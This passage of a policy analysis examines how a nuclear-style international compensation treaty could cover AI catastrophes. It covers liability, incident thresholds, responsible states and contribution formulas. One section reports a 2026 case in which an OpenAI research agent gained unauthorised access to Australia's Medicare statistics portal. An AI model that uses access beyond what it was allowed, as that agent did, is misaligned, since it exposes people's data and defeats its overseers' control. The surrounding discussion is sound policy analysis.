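The proposal depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals have little to fear. Developers would plausibly have an incentive to watch their rivals, but this also assumes that they can see enough of each other's work to judge it, which competitors normally try to prevent.

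A government could use the same formula to recover a treaty contribution from its AI developers, as section 934 does from nuclear suppliers. Suppose a state has four developers, W, X, Y and Z, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent based on their riskiness. The state owes US$300 million towards an AI catastrophe. The table shows who would finally pay if a developer in another member state caused it, and if W caused it and went bankrupt.

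| US$ million | Foreign developer responsible | W bankrupt, other shares unchanged | W bankrupt, others cover its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Z | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Recovery works best in the first case, because none of the four has just paid for a catastrophe of its own. Section 934 also covers only accidents abroad. The American experience suggests that a government should settle its formula before it joins, since firms will dispute every measure of risk once they know it will determine what they pay.

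### When the developers are insolvent

If W is responsible, its rivals may have little money left for the treaty contribution. Suppose W causes US$100 billion of damage and can pay US$20 billion. Under shared residual liability, X, Y and Z already owe the other US$80 billion. Charging them another US$300 million for the treaty adds nothing for victims if that debt has bankrupted them. Friedman uses the coronavirus pandemic as a comparison, which cost the United States an estimated US$16 trillion, more than any group of companies could cover.

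The catastrophe could also weaken the other developers before they have to pay any compensation. Governments might suspend similar models, and investors might withdraw. After Fukushima, many of Japan's reactors stood idle while the companies that owned them helped finance the compensation.

A government could avoid part of this problem by collecting an annual levy from developers in advance. As with a standing nuclear fund, the money might sit unused for decades. But the levy need not be large if it only has to cover a contribution of a few hundred million dollars.

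Because the state is the debtor under the treaty, the government would still owe the other members US$300 million if all four developers failed, and victims abroad could still count on that money. In the oil system, the company owes the money. If a contributor is plainly insolvent, the assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority to stop pursuing it, and the Fund then has to raise the missing amount from the other contributors. That is tolerable when companies in 59 territories contribute and no country accounts for more than about 17 per cent of the oil, but it would be much harder with a handful of AI developers.

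### When the developers are foreign

Most members of an AI treaty would have no frontier developer to charge. If New Zealand had none, it could not apply a version of section 934 to its own developers, so its taxpayers would pay unless it charged foreign firms.

A government could charge foreign developers according to their sales in its territory, much as the oil funds charge for oil where it lands, wherever it was loaded. A multinational oil company therefore contributes in each member state where it receives enough oil. A developer with no assets in the territory could refuse to pay, so the treaty would have to oblige its home state to enforce the debt. Even with a working treaty, politics can stop payments. Lloyd's List reported in *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* that Iran wanted leniency for countries that cannot pay because of sanctions. Contributors in Russia are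 at least two years behind with their payments to the 1992 Fund.

A levy modelled more closely on the oil levy would charge businesses that buy large amounts of AI services. There are many of them, a government can collect from those on its own territory, and most would probably survive the failure of a developer. But they have little influence over how a developer trains or tests its models, beyond switching to another developer. A levy on customers would therefore raise money more reliably than a levy on developers, but do less to prevent a catastrophe.

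## Which AI incident would count, and which state would answer for it

Before the members of an AI treaty could call on each other for money, they would have to agree on whether an incident had happened, which company was liable and which state had to pay first. The nuclear conventions settle these points fairly easily, because a reactor stands in one place and one company runs it. A frontier model can run in many countries at once, and several companies may have shaped what it does.

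### One incident or many

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. The damage has to come from radiation, which instruments can detect. There is no minimum number of deaths or amount of loss, so a small leak that causes such damage is an incident, but the other members pay nothing until the first tier of compensation runs out.

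An AI treaty could copy this wording, but "the same origin" would be much harder to apply. Suppose a developer is liable for up to US$1 billion per incident and the member states provide up to another US$500 million. A faulty update to its model then causes US$3 billion of damage, spread evenly over ten countries. If this is one incident, the developer owes US$1 billion, the member states pay their US$500 million and half the damage goes uncompensated. If the US$300 million of damage in each country counts as a separate incident, the developer owes the full US$3 billion and the member states owe nothing. The developer would argue for one incident and the member states for ten. Victims would prefer ten only if the developer could pay more than the US$1.5 billion they would receive for one.

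The origin of an incident might be the model, a faulty update or a user's instruction. If it is the model, everything that goes wrong with it over the years is one incident under one liability limit. If it is the user's instruction, a fault that reaches a million users becomes a million small incidents. Defining an incident by a single defect or a single deliberate misuse would avoid both results, though lawyers would still argue about where one defect ends and another begins.

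Trout uses the term "Critical AI Occurrence" for an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. An AI agent that enters a water company's control system and does US$5 million of damage would qualify if it had come close to poisoning a city. Under the nuclear definition, a grave and imminent threat also counts as an incident, but victims can claim only the cost of preventing the damage. For AI, that cost alone could exhaust the first tier without anyone being hurt, for example if a dangerous flaw forced utilities in forty countries to replace their software.

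### Thresholds in deaths, money and types of failure

Trout leaves the criteria open, suggesting that they might include a sum of money, particular technical failures, threats such as biological weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. American bills from 2026 are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that an advocacy group wrote for state legislatures. It would make developers strictly liable for harm that passes any of these thresholds:

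- 100 deaths;
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness;
- US$1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte on federal oversight of AI developers, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion of property loss, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition shows what a narrower test would leave out, though it was not written for compensation. The table applies both texts to events involving a frontier model.

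| Event | Model bill | FRONTIER Act definition |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot's dosing errors kill 120 people in fifteen countries over ten months | Counts | Does not count: no single incident and no listed failure |
| An unsupervised agent steals US$1.5 billion from banks in a weekend | Counts if stolen money is property damage | Counts |
| A faulty model shuts down an American state's hospital computers for a week, costing US$400 million | Probably counts as disruption of critical infrastructure | Does not count |
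| A false AI-written report wipes US$5 billion off share prices | Probably does not count | Does not count: lost share value is excluded |

The model bill counts the chatbot deaths because it adds up the harm from all of one developer's models over twelve months. This avoids the argument about origins, but it can combine unrelated failures. Sixty deaths from a chatbot and forty-five from an agent in a chemical plant would together pass the threshold of 100.

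Each kind of threshold has a weakness. With a threshold of 100 deaths, a single death can decide which law applies. A money threshold favours rich countries, because compensation for the same harm is lower where incomes are low. If courts award US$1 million for each death, 1,000 deaths reach US$1 billion, but at US$50,000 each they come to US$50 million. A list of qualifying failures may leave out the kind that occurs.

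If special liability rules apply only to catastrophes, someone who sues in the first week cannot know which rules will govern the case, because nobody yet knows the final toll. Nuclear victims do not face this uncertainty, since the same rules apply to accidents of every size. An AI treaty could reduce the uncertainty by defining an incident by its cause and requiring other states to pay only when the damage exceeds the first tier. The drawback is that developers would also be strictly liable for small incidents of the same kind.

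Politicians can also use the same thresholds to limit liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill would limit when people can sue developers over "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least US$1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The bill would protect only developers that publish safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. If a treaty's first tier relied on national liability law, a law like this could leave a gap below the shared tier.

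### Which company would be liable

Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant liable and protects the company that designed it. Most proposals for AI would instead put liability on the developer, which resembles the reactor designer. The difference matters less when a developer runs its model on its own servers and sells access, because it is then both designer and operator.

Trout bases the case for holding developers liable on research into smaller AI accidents, which finds that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Deployers, the businesses that put the models to use, can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than their customers. Developers would be liable even if they had been careful, but a victim who caused the harm or failed to limit it could lose compensation.

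In return, Trout would cap their liability and require them to insure. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a cap well above that amount should not make it much more careless. If insurance is also compulsory, victims can receive more than they would from an uninsured company with unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above US$200 billion would make companies any more careful. That figure is more than 500 times the Brussels shared tier, and insurers have struggled to cover far smaller sums for reactors.

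Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias in the market, where the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Their premiums would be based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Because insurers would have to pool their money for such large risks, Trout expects them to inspect developers and pay for safety research. The precedent is the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body once told a utility's board about warnings that had been ignored, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive. Other scholars are more sceptical of regulation by insurers, and Trout offers it only as a supplement to public regulation.

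The case for making the deployer liable is strongest when the deployer makes the dangerous choice, for example when a hospital lets a chatbot set doses without a doctor's approval. But there may be thousands of deployers, and few could insure against a catastrophe. The company that hosts the computers is easier to find and often has more money, but it usually has little say over what its customers' models do. A treaty could require hosts to keep records and shut down a dangerous model without making them liable for the damage.

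The Future of Life Institute's model bill exempts independent deployers and hosts and makes all the developers who contributed to a model jointly liable. A victim could then collect everything from one developer, which could recover part of it from the others. This is close to the nuclear rule for accidents involving several operators whose damage cannot reasonably be separated. Victims could still sue a deployer under other laws, so liability would not be fully channelled to developers. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, would allow joint liability across the whole chain of companies. That would give victims more companies to collect from, but it would be hard to combine with a shared tier, because the other members would need to know when the first tier had run out. That could take years if ten companies and their insurers were in court.

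Models with public weights are the hardest case. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the developer. Under the Convention's Annex, a nuclear operator that ships material stays liable until another operator accepts liability in writing or, without such an agreement, takes charge of the material. No one takes charge of a model that thousands of people have copied, so this rule would keep the original developer liable indefinitely.

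The Future of Life Institute's bill limits this liability to foreseeable harm in the five years after release. If a developer published a model in 2027 and criminals used an altered copy in 2033, the developer would no longer be liable under this rule. The person who altered it would probably fall outside the bill too, since it covers only developers that have trained a model with enormous computing power, with a suggested minimum of 10²⁶ operations. The victims would then have to rely on ordinary law. The oil funds paid for the Gulfstream spill without knowing who owned the barge, and an AI treaty could similarly let the shared tier pay from the first dollar when no company is liable.

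### Which state would stand behind the developer

The responsible state would take the place of the Installation State. It would set the developer's liability, require the developer to insure, and cover any shortfall in the first tier, so it should be a state that can control the developer before an incident. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke warns that the very different AI rules countries are writing make it harder to act on shared rules of responsibility when harm crosses borders. There are four obvious ways to choose the state.

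One option is to make the state where the model was trained answer for the incident. That state can inspect the data centre and refuse it a permit. But a developer may rent computers in several states to train one model, and can move the weights abroad once training ends. The state would also be guaranteeing a foreign company's behaviour just because the company once rented computers there.

Holding the state where the servers are located responsible would be the closest equivalent of the nuclear rule. But a popular model runs in many data centres at once, and its provider can move requests between them from minute to minute, so damage from a single fault could come from servers in a dozen states.

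The treaty could assign responsibility to the state where the developer has its seat. This usually identifies a single state, whose courts can reach the company and its assets. But a company can move to wherever insurance requirements are lowest, as shipowners have done by registering their ships abroad. The treaty could reduce this problem by using the seat of the parent company that controls development.

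The state that licenses the model could answer for an incident. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has a limited version of this rule. If an installation is not in any state's territory, for example on the high seas, the Installation State is the member "by which or under the authority of which" it is operated. Applying the rule to AI would make this exception the general rule.

Licensing identifies a single responsible state only if each model has one licensing state under the treaty. If every country where people use a model licenses it separately, the model could have dozens. The members could keep a register like the nuclear treaties' lists of reactors, in which one state enters each model and accepts the first-tier guarantee. If a developer refused to register, its model would have no licensing state, so the treaty would need a fallback, most naturally the state where the developer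 has its seat.

Such a register would depend on regulators that can examine models before release. The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, but it would not license each model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is not enough on its own and that public institutions or neutral experts must check how developers investigate risks. A state that had done those checks would have better grounds for guaranteeing the developer's debts.

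Space law can make several states liable for the same damage. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground. The state that launches an object, the one that pays for the launch and the one whose territory or facility is used can all count as launching states, and they are jointly liable. This protects victims, but an AI version could make a state liable for a large sum because of one data centre.

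### Three cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company said it learned of the breach only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. It told the government on 10 September in an email to an agency's general address, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's reporting.

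Australia directed part of its diplomatic response at OpenAI itself. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. An OpenAI executive later apologised to members of the Australian Parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

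The legal response has focused on punishment and reporting. According to a news report carried by Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Some experts disagreed, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which reportedly include mandatory reporting and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. None of the recommendations described in these reports would create a right to compensation.

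Under a treaty with the nuclear definition, the breach could count as an incident, and OpenAI would owe the cost of securing the portal. It would fall far below the thresholds in either American bill, and Albanese called it minor. A worse breach could also fall below them. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) reports that Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people. If an agent published everyone's medical records and courts awarded each person US$1,000, damages would total about US$27 billion, yet a court might find no injury, property damage or disrupted infrastructure.

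It is also unclear where such an incident happens. The portal is Australian, but the agent may have been running on servers elsewhere. Under the nuclear rule for uncertain locations, the responsible state's courts would hear the claims, so Australian victims might have to sue in the United States. The nuclear treaties also rely on governments to notify each other, but in this case the government knew nothing for nearly three months. Disclosure is now voluntary for OpenAI and Anthropic, which told Parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. An AI treaty would need to place that duty on developers.

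In the second case, a company in state A trains a model at home and publishes the weights. A group in state B removes its safeguards, and criminals in thirty states run the altered version on their own computers. In the third, the intelligence service of state G uses another model from A, running on G's own servers, to shut down a neighbour's electricity grid. The table shows which state would answer for each incident under each rule, assuming that A had registered both models.

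| Rule | Agent in the Medicare portal | Open model altered in B | Attack ordered by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | One state or several, depending on the data centres | A for the original, B for the changes | A |
| Place of the servers | One state or several | Up to thirty | G |
| Seat of the developer | United States | A or B | A |
| Registering state | None, without a register | A, until another state registers the altered version | A |

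Registration would make A answerable in the second case, which is harsh because A's taxpayers would guarantee compensation for damage caused by changes that strangers made abroad. A would have a strong reason to restrict open releases, or to require insurance before allowing them. Whether that is good depends on how much one values open models. If B's group also has to register its version, B takes over the guarantee, but people who deliberately remove safeguards are the least likely to register.

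In the third case, only the server rule points to the state that caused the harm, and that state would probably deny it. If the treaty copied the nuclear conventions' exemption for armed conflict, victims of a wartime attack would get no shared money, but the exemption might not cover a secret cyberattack in peacetime. If the treaty excludes such cyberattacks, victims could wait years while governments argue over who was responsible. If it covers them, A and its developer pay first, then the other members, perhaps including G.

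Paying the victims first and recovering the money from G afterwards would avoid the delay. The nuclear right of recourse is too narrow to allow that recovery, so an AI treaty would have to add a claim against the attacking state. It should probably also suspend that state's right to draw on the fund.

### What proof the other members would accept

Victims of a nuclear accident have to prove only that the accident caused their harm, and the contributing states must accept the court's finding with few exceptions. It is easier for those states to accept the finding when the accident leaves radiation that their own scientists can measure.

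With AI, a court may have to establish which model was involved, what it did and whether the damage would have happened anyway. Most of the records that could answer these questions belong to developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs are too secretive about their testing and safety measures for others to assign liability properly after harm occurs, and proposes systematic safety documentation.

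Suppose a group releases a pathogen after months of advice from a model. The court would have to decide how much of that advice the group could have found in public sources. Under the FRONTIER Act definition, help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available and the model contributes materially to the harm. A state facing a US$100 million bill would have good reason to contest both conditions.

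Lawmakers have tried to spare victims this burden of proof. Tran describes reforms that would let courts presume a system defective unless the developer proves otherwise, and the European Union has revised its product liability rules to address the difficulty of proof, though it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. A presumption is fair to a developer that failed to keep records, but less fair to a contributing state, which never had the records and would pay because someone else lost them.

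The treaty could require stricter proof for the shared tier than for the first, but victims might then have to prove their case twice. The nuclear conventions avoid this by allowing a single claim for all the money. A better solution might be for the members to appoint a technical panel with a right to see the developer's logs and a deadline for reporting which model was involved and what it did. The court would still decide on the damage, and states that had helped choose the panel would have little reason to object that a foreign court had guessed at the cause.

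The treaty would also need a rule for mixed causes. Under the Annex, other damage from the same event counts as nuclear damage if the two cannot reasonably be separated. Suppose a storm and an AI-run cyberattack together black out a region and cause US$600 million of damage. If the damage from each cannot reasonably be separated, the same rule in an AI treaty would attribute the whole sum to the AI incident, and the other members could end up paying for storm damage.

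Without a treaty, an injured state can still bring a claim against another state under general international law, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation does not affect that right. In 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal required serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that it directs or controls and must make full reparation for wrongful acts. These rules would cover G's attack if the victim state could prove who ordered it.

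Harm by a private developer is harder to pursue this way, because the injured state normally has to show that the other government failed to take reasonable care. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have prevented a breach that OpenAI says it did not discover until August.

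## How contributions to an AI tier could be divided

Thermal power works well in the nuclear formulas because each reactor's licence states it and a reactor cannot move, although it does not reflect how safe the reactor is. No regulator has set a comparable number for an AI model or a data centre, so an AI treaty would need a substitute.

Contributions to an AI tier could be divided according to the power of AI data centres, the number of AI chips, the computing used to train models, developers' revenue, or the use of AI within each state. Members must be able to measure whichever basis they choose, and companies and governments should find it hard to shift or hide. It should also follow the risk of a catastrophe and, if possible, reward safety.

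### Power and chips

Electric power is the closest equivalent to the nuclear measure. Utilities meter it, permits record it, and satellites can photograph the buildings that use it. The research organisation Epoch AI uses such evidence to build a database of AI data centres. According to its *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing in September 2026, across 86 sites. Two months earlier it had covered about 27 per cent, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch's researchers have no right to enter these buildings, so inspectors with that right could presumably do better.

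A modest charge would probably not persuade a company to build its next data centre in a country outside the treaty. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that the speed at which a country can supply power matters more to investors' returns than energy costs or tax incentives. If members divided a US$10 billion tier in proportion to their shares of 30,000 MW of AI data centres, a 100 MW centre would add US$33 million to its host state's maximum bill. With a 1 per cent chance each year that members must pay the whole tier, the expected cost would be US$330,000 a year, compared with about US$60 million a year for the centre's electricity at US$70 per megawatt-hour.

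Dividing contributions by data-centre power would track risk less well, because a megawatt used to train a frontier model would count the same as one used to recommend films. It would also charge the country that hosts the computers, whoever uses them. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They would owe contributions for data centres that run American models.

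Counting chips comes closer to measuring the computing itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they end up, according to a Taiwanese press report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). According to the same report, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. If members divided US$10 billion by the Brussels formula, each percentage point of AI computing would cost US$65 million, so counting chips instead of computing power would raise China's bill by about US$500 million.

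Chip performance can be measured in several ways, and the results differ. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty would have to name one benchmark and keep to it. Epoch usually expresses total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare every chip with a widely used Nvidia model.

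Chips are small, and people already smuggle them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If a government with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing left a third of its own undeclared, its share would fall to 6.9 per cent and it would save about US$200 million on the Brussels bill.

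Members would also have to decide which chips count as each country's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Counting by owner or by location can make a country's role look large or small. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which covers the whole AI supply chain, links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions and activity on Swiss soil to one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four are located in Vietnam.

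The location of chips is a better basis for a treaty than their ownership, because an inspector can count the chips in a building, while a company can quickly transfer ownership to a subsidiary. However, the state that contributes for the chips may not be the state responsible for the model. If the United States registers a model that runs mostly in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates contribute for the computers while the United States guarantees the first tier.

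### Training, revenue and use

The computing used to train a model is probably the best measure of its risk, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable and so can do more damage. American bills already use it to decide which developers to cover. But only the developer knows the exact amount, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the company publishes.

Basing contributions on training also requires a rule for assigning models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each system to the country of its main developer. The writer Dror Poleg, whose charts use a similar database, divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved. A model that an American company builds with a smaller French partner would be wholly American under the first method and half French under the second.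 On Poleg's count, the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training, so almost every other member would contribute only according to its ability to pay.

A model's size is also a less reliable guide to its capability than it was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which roughly matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks although Grok 4 has almost 90 times as many parameters. A dangerous model might therefore count for very little in a formula based on scale.

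Revenue is a practical measure because auditors already check it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If those eight companies were the whole industry, the United States would pay 91 per cent of this part of the bill and China 9 per cent. But some Chinese companies earn money from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and accountants would have to separate out the AI share. Multinational companies can also book sales in whichever country suits them, as they do for tax. A developer that gives its model away might have no revenue, even if the model is dangerous.

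Dividing contributions by use would charge the people who benefit from AI. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with about 100 million users, but revenue per user is higher in North America and Europe. A charge per user would therefore fall heavily on India, and a charge on spending would fall on richer countries. Use reflects how much a country could lose in a catastrophe more than how much danger it creates. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on AI has more to lose, but its government can do little about how a foreign company trains the model. A count of users would also miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

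| Measure | Can members measure it? | Can anyone shift or hide it? | Does it follow risk? | Does it reward safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power of reactors | Yes, from the licence | Hardly | Roughly | No |
| AI data-centre power | Yes, for large sites | New sites can go elsewhere | Weakly | No |
| AI chips, by performance | Fairly well | Yes, by smuggling | Somewhat | No |
| Training computing | Only with the developer's records | Yes | Best of the five | No |
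| Developers' revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Yes, on paper | Weakly | No |
| Use within the state | Partly | Yes | Follows exposure instead | No |

The closest equivalent to thermal power is the number of chips located in each state, weighted by their performance. The amount of computing used for training is a better measure of danger, and members might add it once developers have to keep records that an inspector can check. Neither nuclear convention uses a measure that rewards safety, so a treaty that waited for one would set a stricter standard than they do.

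### Models that nobody can withdraw

A reactor no longer counts in either nuclear formula once its operator has removed the fuel and stored it safely. Scrapping chips is an equivalent step, because an inspector can watch the operator do it. Deleting the weights of a model that a company runs only on its own servers is a weaker equivalent, because the company would struggle to prove that no copy survives.

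A state can close a reactor, but it cannot withdraw published weights. Suppose developers in one state train ten models, using 10²⁶ operations for each, and publish the weights of four. The state then closes its whole AI industry. If the formula counts every model that still exists, the six unpublished models drop out but the four published ones count indefinitely, so taxpayers keep paying for an industry that no longer exists. If the formula counts only the models that developers still offer, the state pays nothing, although somebody could still use one of the four to cause a catastrophe. A formula based on chips avoids the question by charging whichever state hosts the computers that run the copies.

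A compromise would be to count each published model for a fixed period, and for less each year. The Future of Life Institute's model bill limits a developer's liability for published weights to five years, and a treaty could use the same period. The four models would then count as four in the first year, 3.2 in the second and nothing from the sixth. The danger may not fade on this schedule, because people can keep improving an old model. But newer models would probably account for a growing share of the total risk, and a permanent charge would deter developers from publishing weights, which only some members would welcome.

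### Measures of ability to pay

The Brussels formula measures a state's ability to pay by its GDP, and the 1997 convention uses its UN assessment rate. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from each state's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent each.

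The choice between GDP and the UN scale matters most for large countries with low incomes, because the UN scale gives them a discount. India has about 3.4 per cent of world GDP but a UN rate of 1.106 per cent. The Brussels formula would divide US$3.5 billion of a US$10 billion tier by ability to pay. India would owe about US$120 million of that by GDP but about US$39 million by its UN rate, and other states would have to make up the difference.

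UN rates are practical because nearly every government already accepts them. But the General Assembly revises them only every three years, and the changes can be abrupt. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's rate rose by 4.75 points in the latest revision, to 20.004 per cent. Under a cap like the 1997 one, that revision would have raised China's maximum contribution towards US$10 billion by US$475 million.

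Agreeing on a rate also does not guarantee that states will pay. The United States was assessed US$820.4 million for the UN regular budget in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center (2025), but the advocacy group Better World Campaign reports that it paid nothing towards that budget that year.

### Dividing US$10 billion

The following results are illustrations. They apply the nuclear formulas to AI, which no treaty does, and the US$10 billion is an invented sum.

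Estimates of national shares differ with the date and the method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's newer figures, which trace chips through customs records and add those made in China, show about 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share is still rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent of new computing from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

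The example uses Epoch's 72 and 10 per cent. India represents a middle-sized member, with 1.6 per cent according to a Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live. The GDP figures are round assumptions close to 2025 levels. The US figure is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment's statement that US$670 billion is about 2 per cent of US GDP. An error of US$1 trillion in one country's GDP would change its bill by less than US$30 million.

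| | Share of AI computing | GDP (US$ trillion) | UN rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 31 | 22% |
| China | 10% | 19 | 20.004% |
| India | 1.6% | 4 | 1.106% |
| All other states | 16.4% | 63 | 56.89% |

With AI computing in place of thermal power, the Brussels formula gives these contributions when every state joins, when China stays out and when the United States stays out:

| US$ billion | All states | Without China | Without the United States |
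|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.61 | 6.31 | – |
| China | 1.22 | – | 3.09 |
| India | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| All other states | 2.95 | 3.43 | 6.37 |
| Total (rounded) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The other members would pay about an eighth to a sixth more without China, and more than twice as much without the United States. China's contribution also depends the most on which data are used. Using Pilz and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent instead of Epoch's 10 per cent would add US$325 million to it in the first case.

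For the 1997 formula, the example assumes a charge per unit of computing high enough to raise US$10 billion before the cap, whichever states join. The incident starts in one of the "other states", so the cap (UN rate plus 8 percentage points) applies to both the United States and China.

| US$ billion | All states: formula | All states: capped | Without China: formula | Without China: capped | Without the United States: formula | Without the United States: capped |
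|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.75 | 3.00 | 7.52 | 3.00 | – | – |
| China | 1.09 | 1.09 | – | – | 3.48 | 2.80 |
| India | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All other states | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Total (rounded) | 10 | 6.25 | 10 | 5.48 | 10 | 9.32 |

The cap limits the American contribution to US$3 billion, which is 30 per cent of US$10 billion, and victims lose the other US$3.75 billion that the formula would have charged the United States. If an American developer causes the incident, the cap does not apply to the United States, so it pays US$6.75 billion, the other members pay US$3.25 billion, and victims receive the full US$10 billion. Incidents caused by American developers could well be the more common case, since so many frontier developers are American.

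Victims seem to do better without the United States only because the charge per unit of computing is more than three and a half times as high. The 1997 convention fixes its rate in the treaty, so a fairer comparison keeps the rate that raises US$10 billion when every state joins. At that rate, an incident in one of the other states raises US$6.25 billion with full membership, US$4.93 billion without China and US$2.61 billion without the United States.

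These totals assume that none of the "other states" reaches its cap. That is a safe assumption while the United States is a member, since Epoch AI described even Germany, Japan and France as marginal hosts of AI computing in 2025. It is less safe without the United States, because Malaysia, with a UN rate of 0.326 per cent, would then reach its cap if it hosted more than about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI computing.

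### A tier of US$100 billion

The damage from an AI catastrophe could far exceed US$10 billion. If members hosted 30,000 MW of AI computing and divided a US$100 billion tier by power alone, they would pay about US$3.3 million per megawatt. At the 1997 convention's rate of SDR 300 (about US$420) per megawatt, they would raise only US$14 million, even with the extra 10 per cent. AI data centres use far less power than reactors produce, so a treaty could not use the nuclear rate.

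On this basis the United States, with 72 per cent of the computing, would owe US$72 billion. That is about 11 per cent of the US$670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects the country's largest technology companies to spend on computing this year. The American government could recover that sum from the companies only over several years, and only if they were still solvent.

The charge per megawatt needed to raise the same US$100 billion would fall as the industry grows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have 21,000 MW in 2031, around 5 per cent of the total, which implies about 420,000 MW worldwide and a charge of about US$240,000 per megawatt. A treaty could instead fix the rate, as the 1997 convention does, and let the tier grow. At US$333,000 per megawatt, the tier would provide US$10 billion at 30,000 MW and US$140 billion at 420,000 MW. Governments might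 be reluctant to sign a promise that could grow fourteenfold in a few years, although the damage they are insuring against might grow too.

US$100 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of world GDP, but dividing it by AI activity would put nearly three-quarters of the bill on one country. If members divided it by GDP alone, the United States would owe US$26 billion, China US$16 billion, and India, which has very little of the computing, US$3.4 billion. Most members would reasonably object that they were paying for an American industry.

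### Premiums that reflect risk

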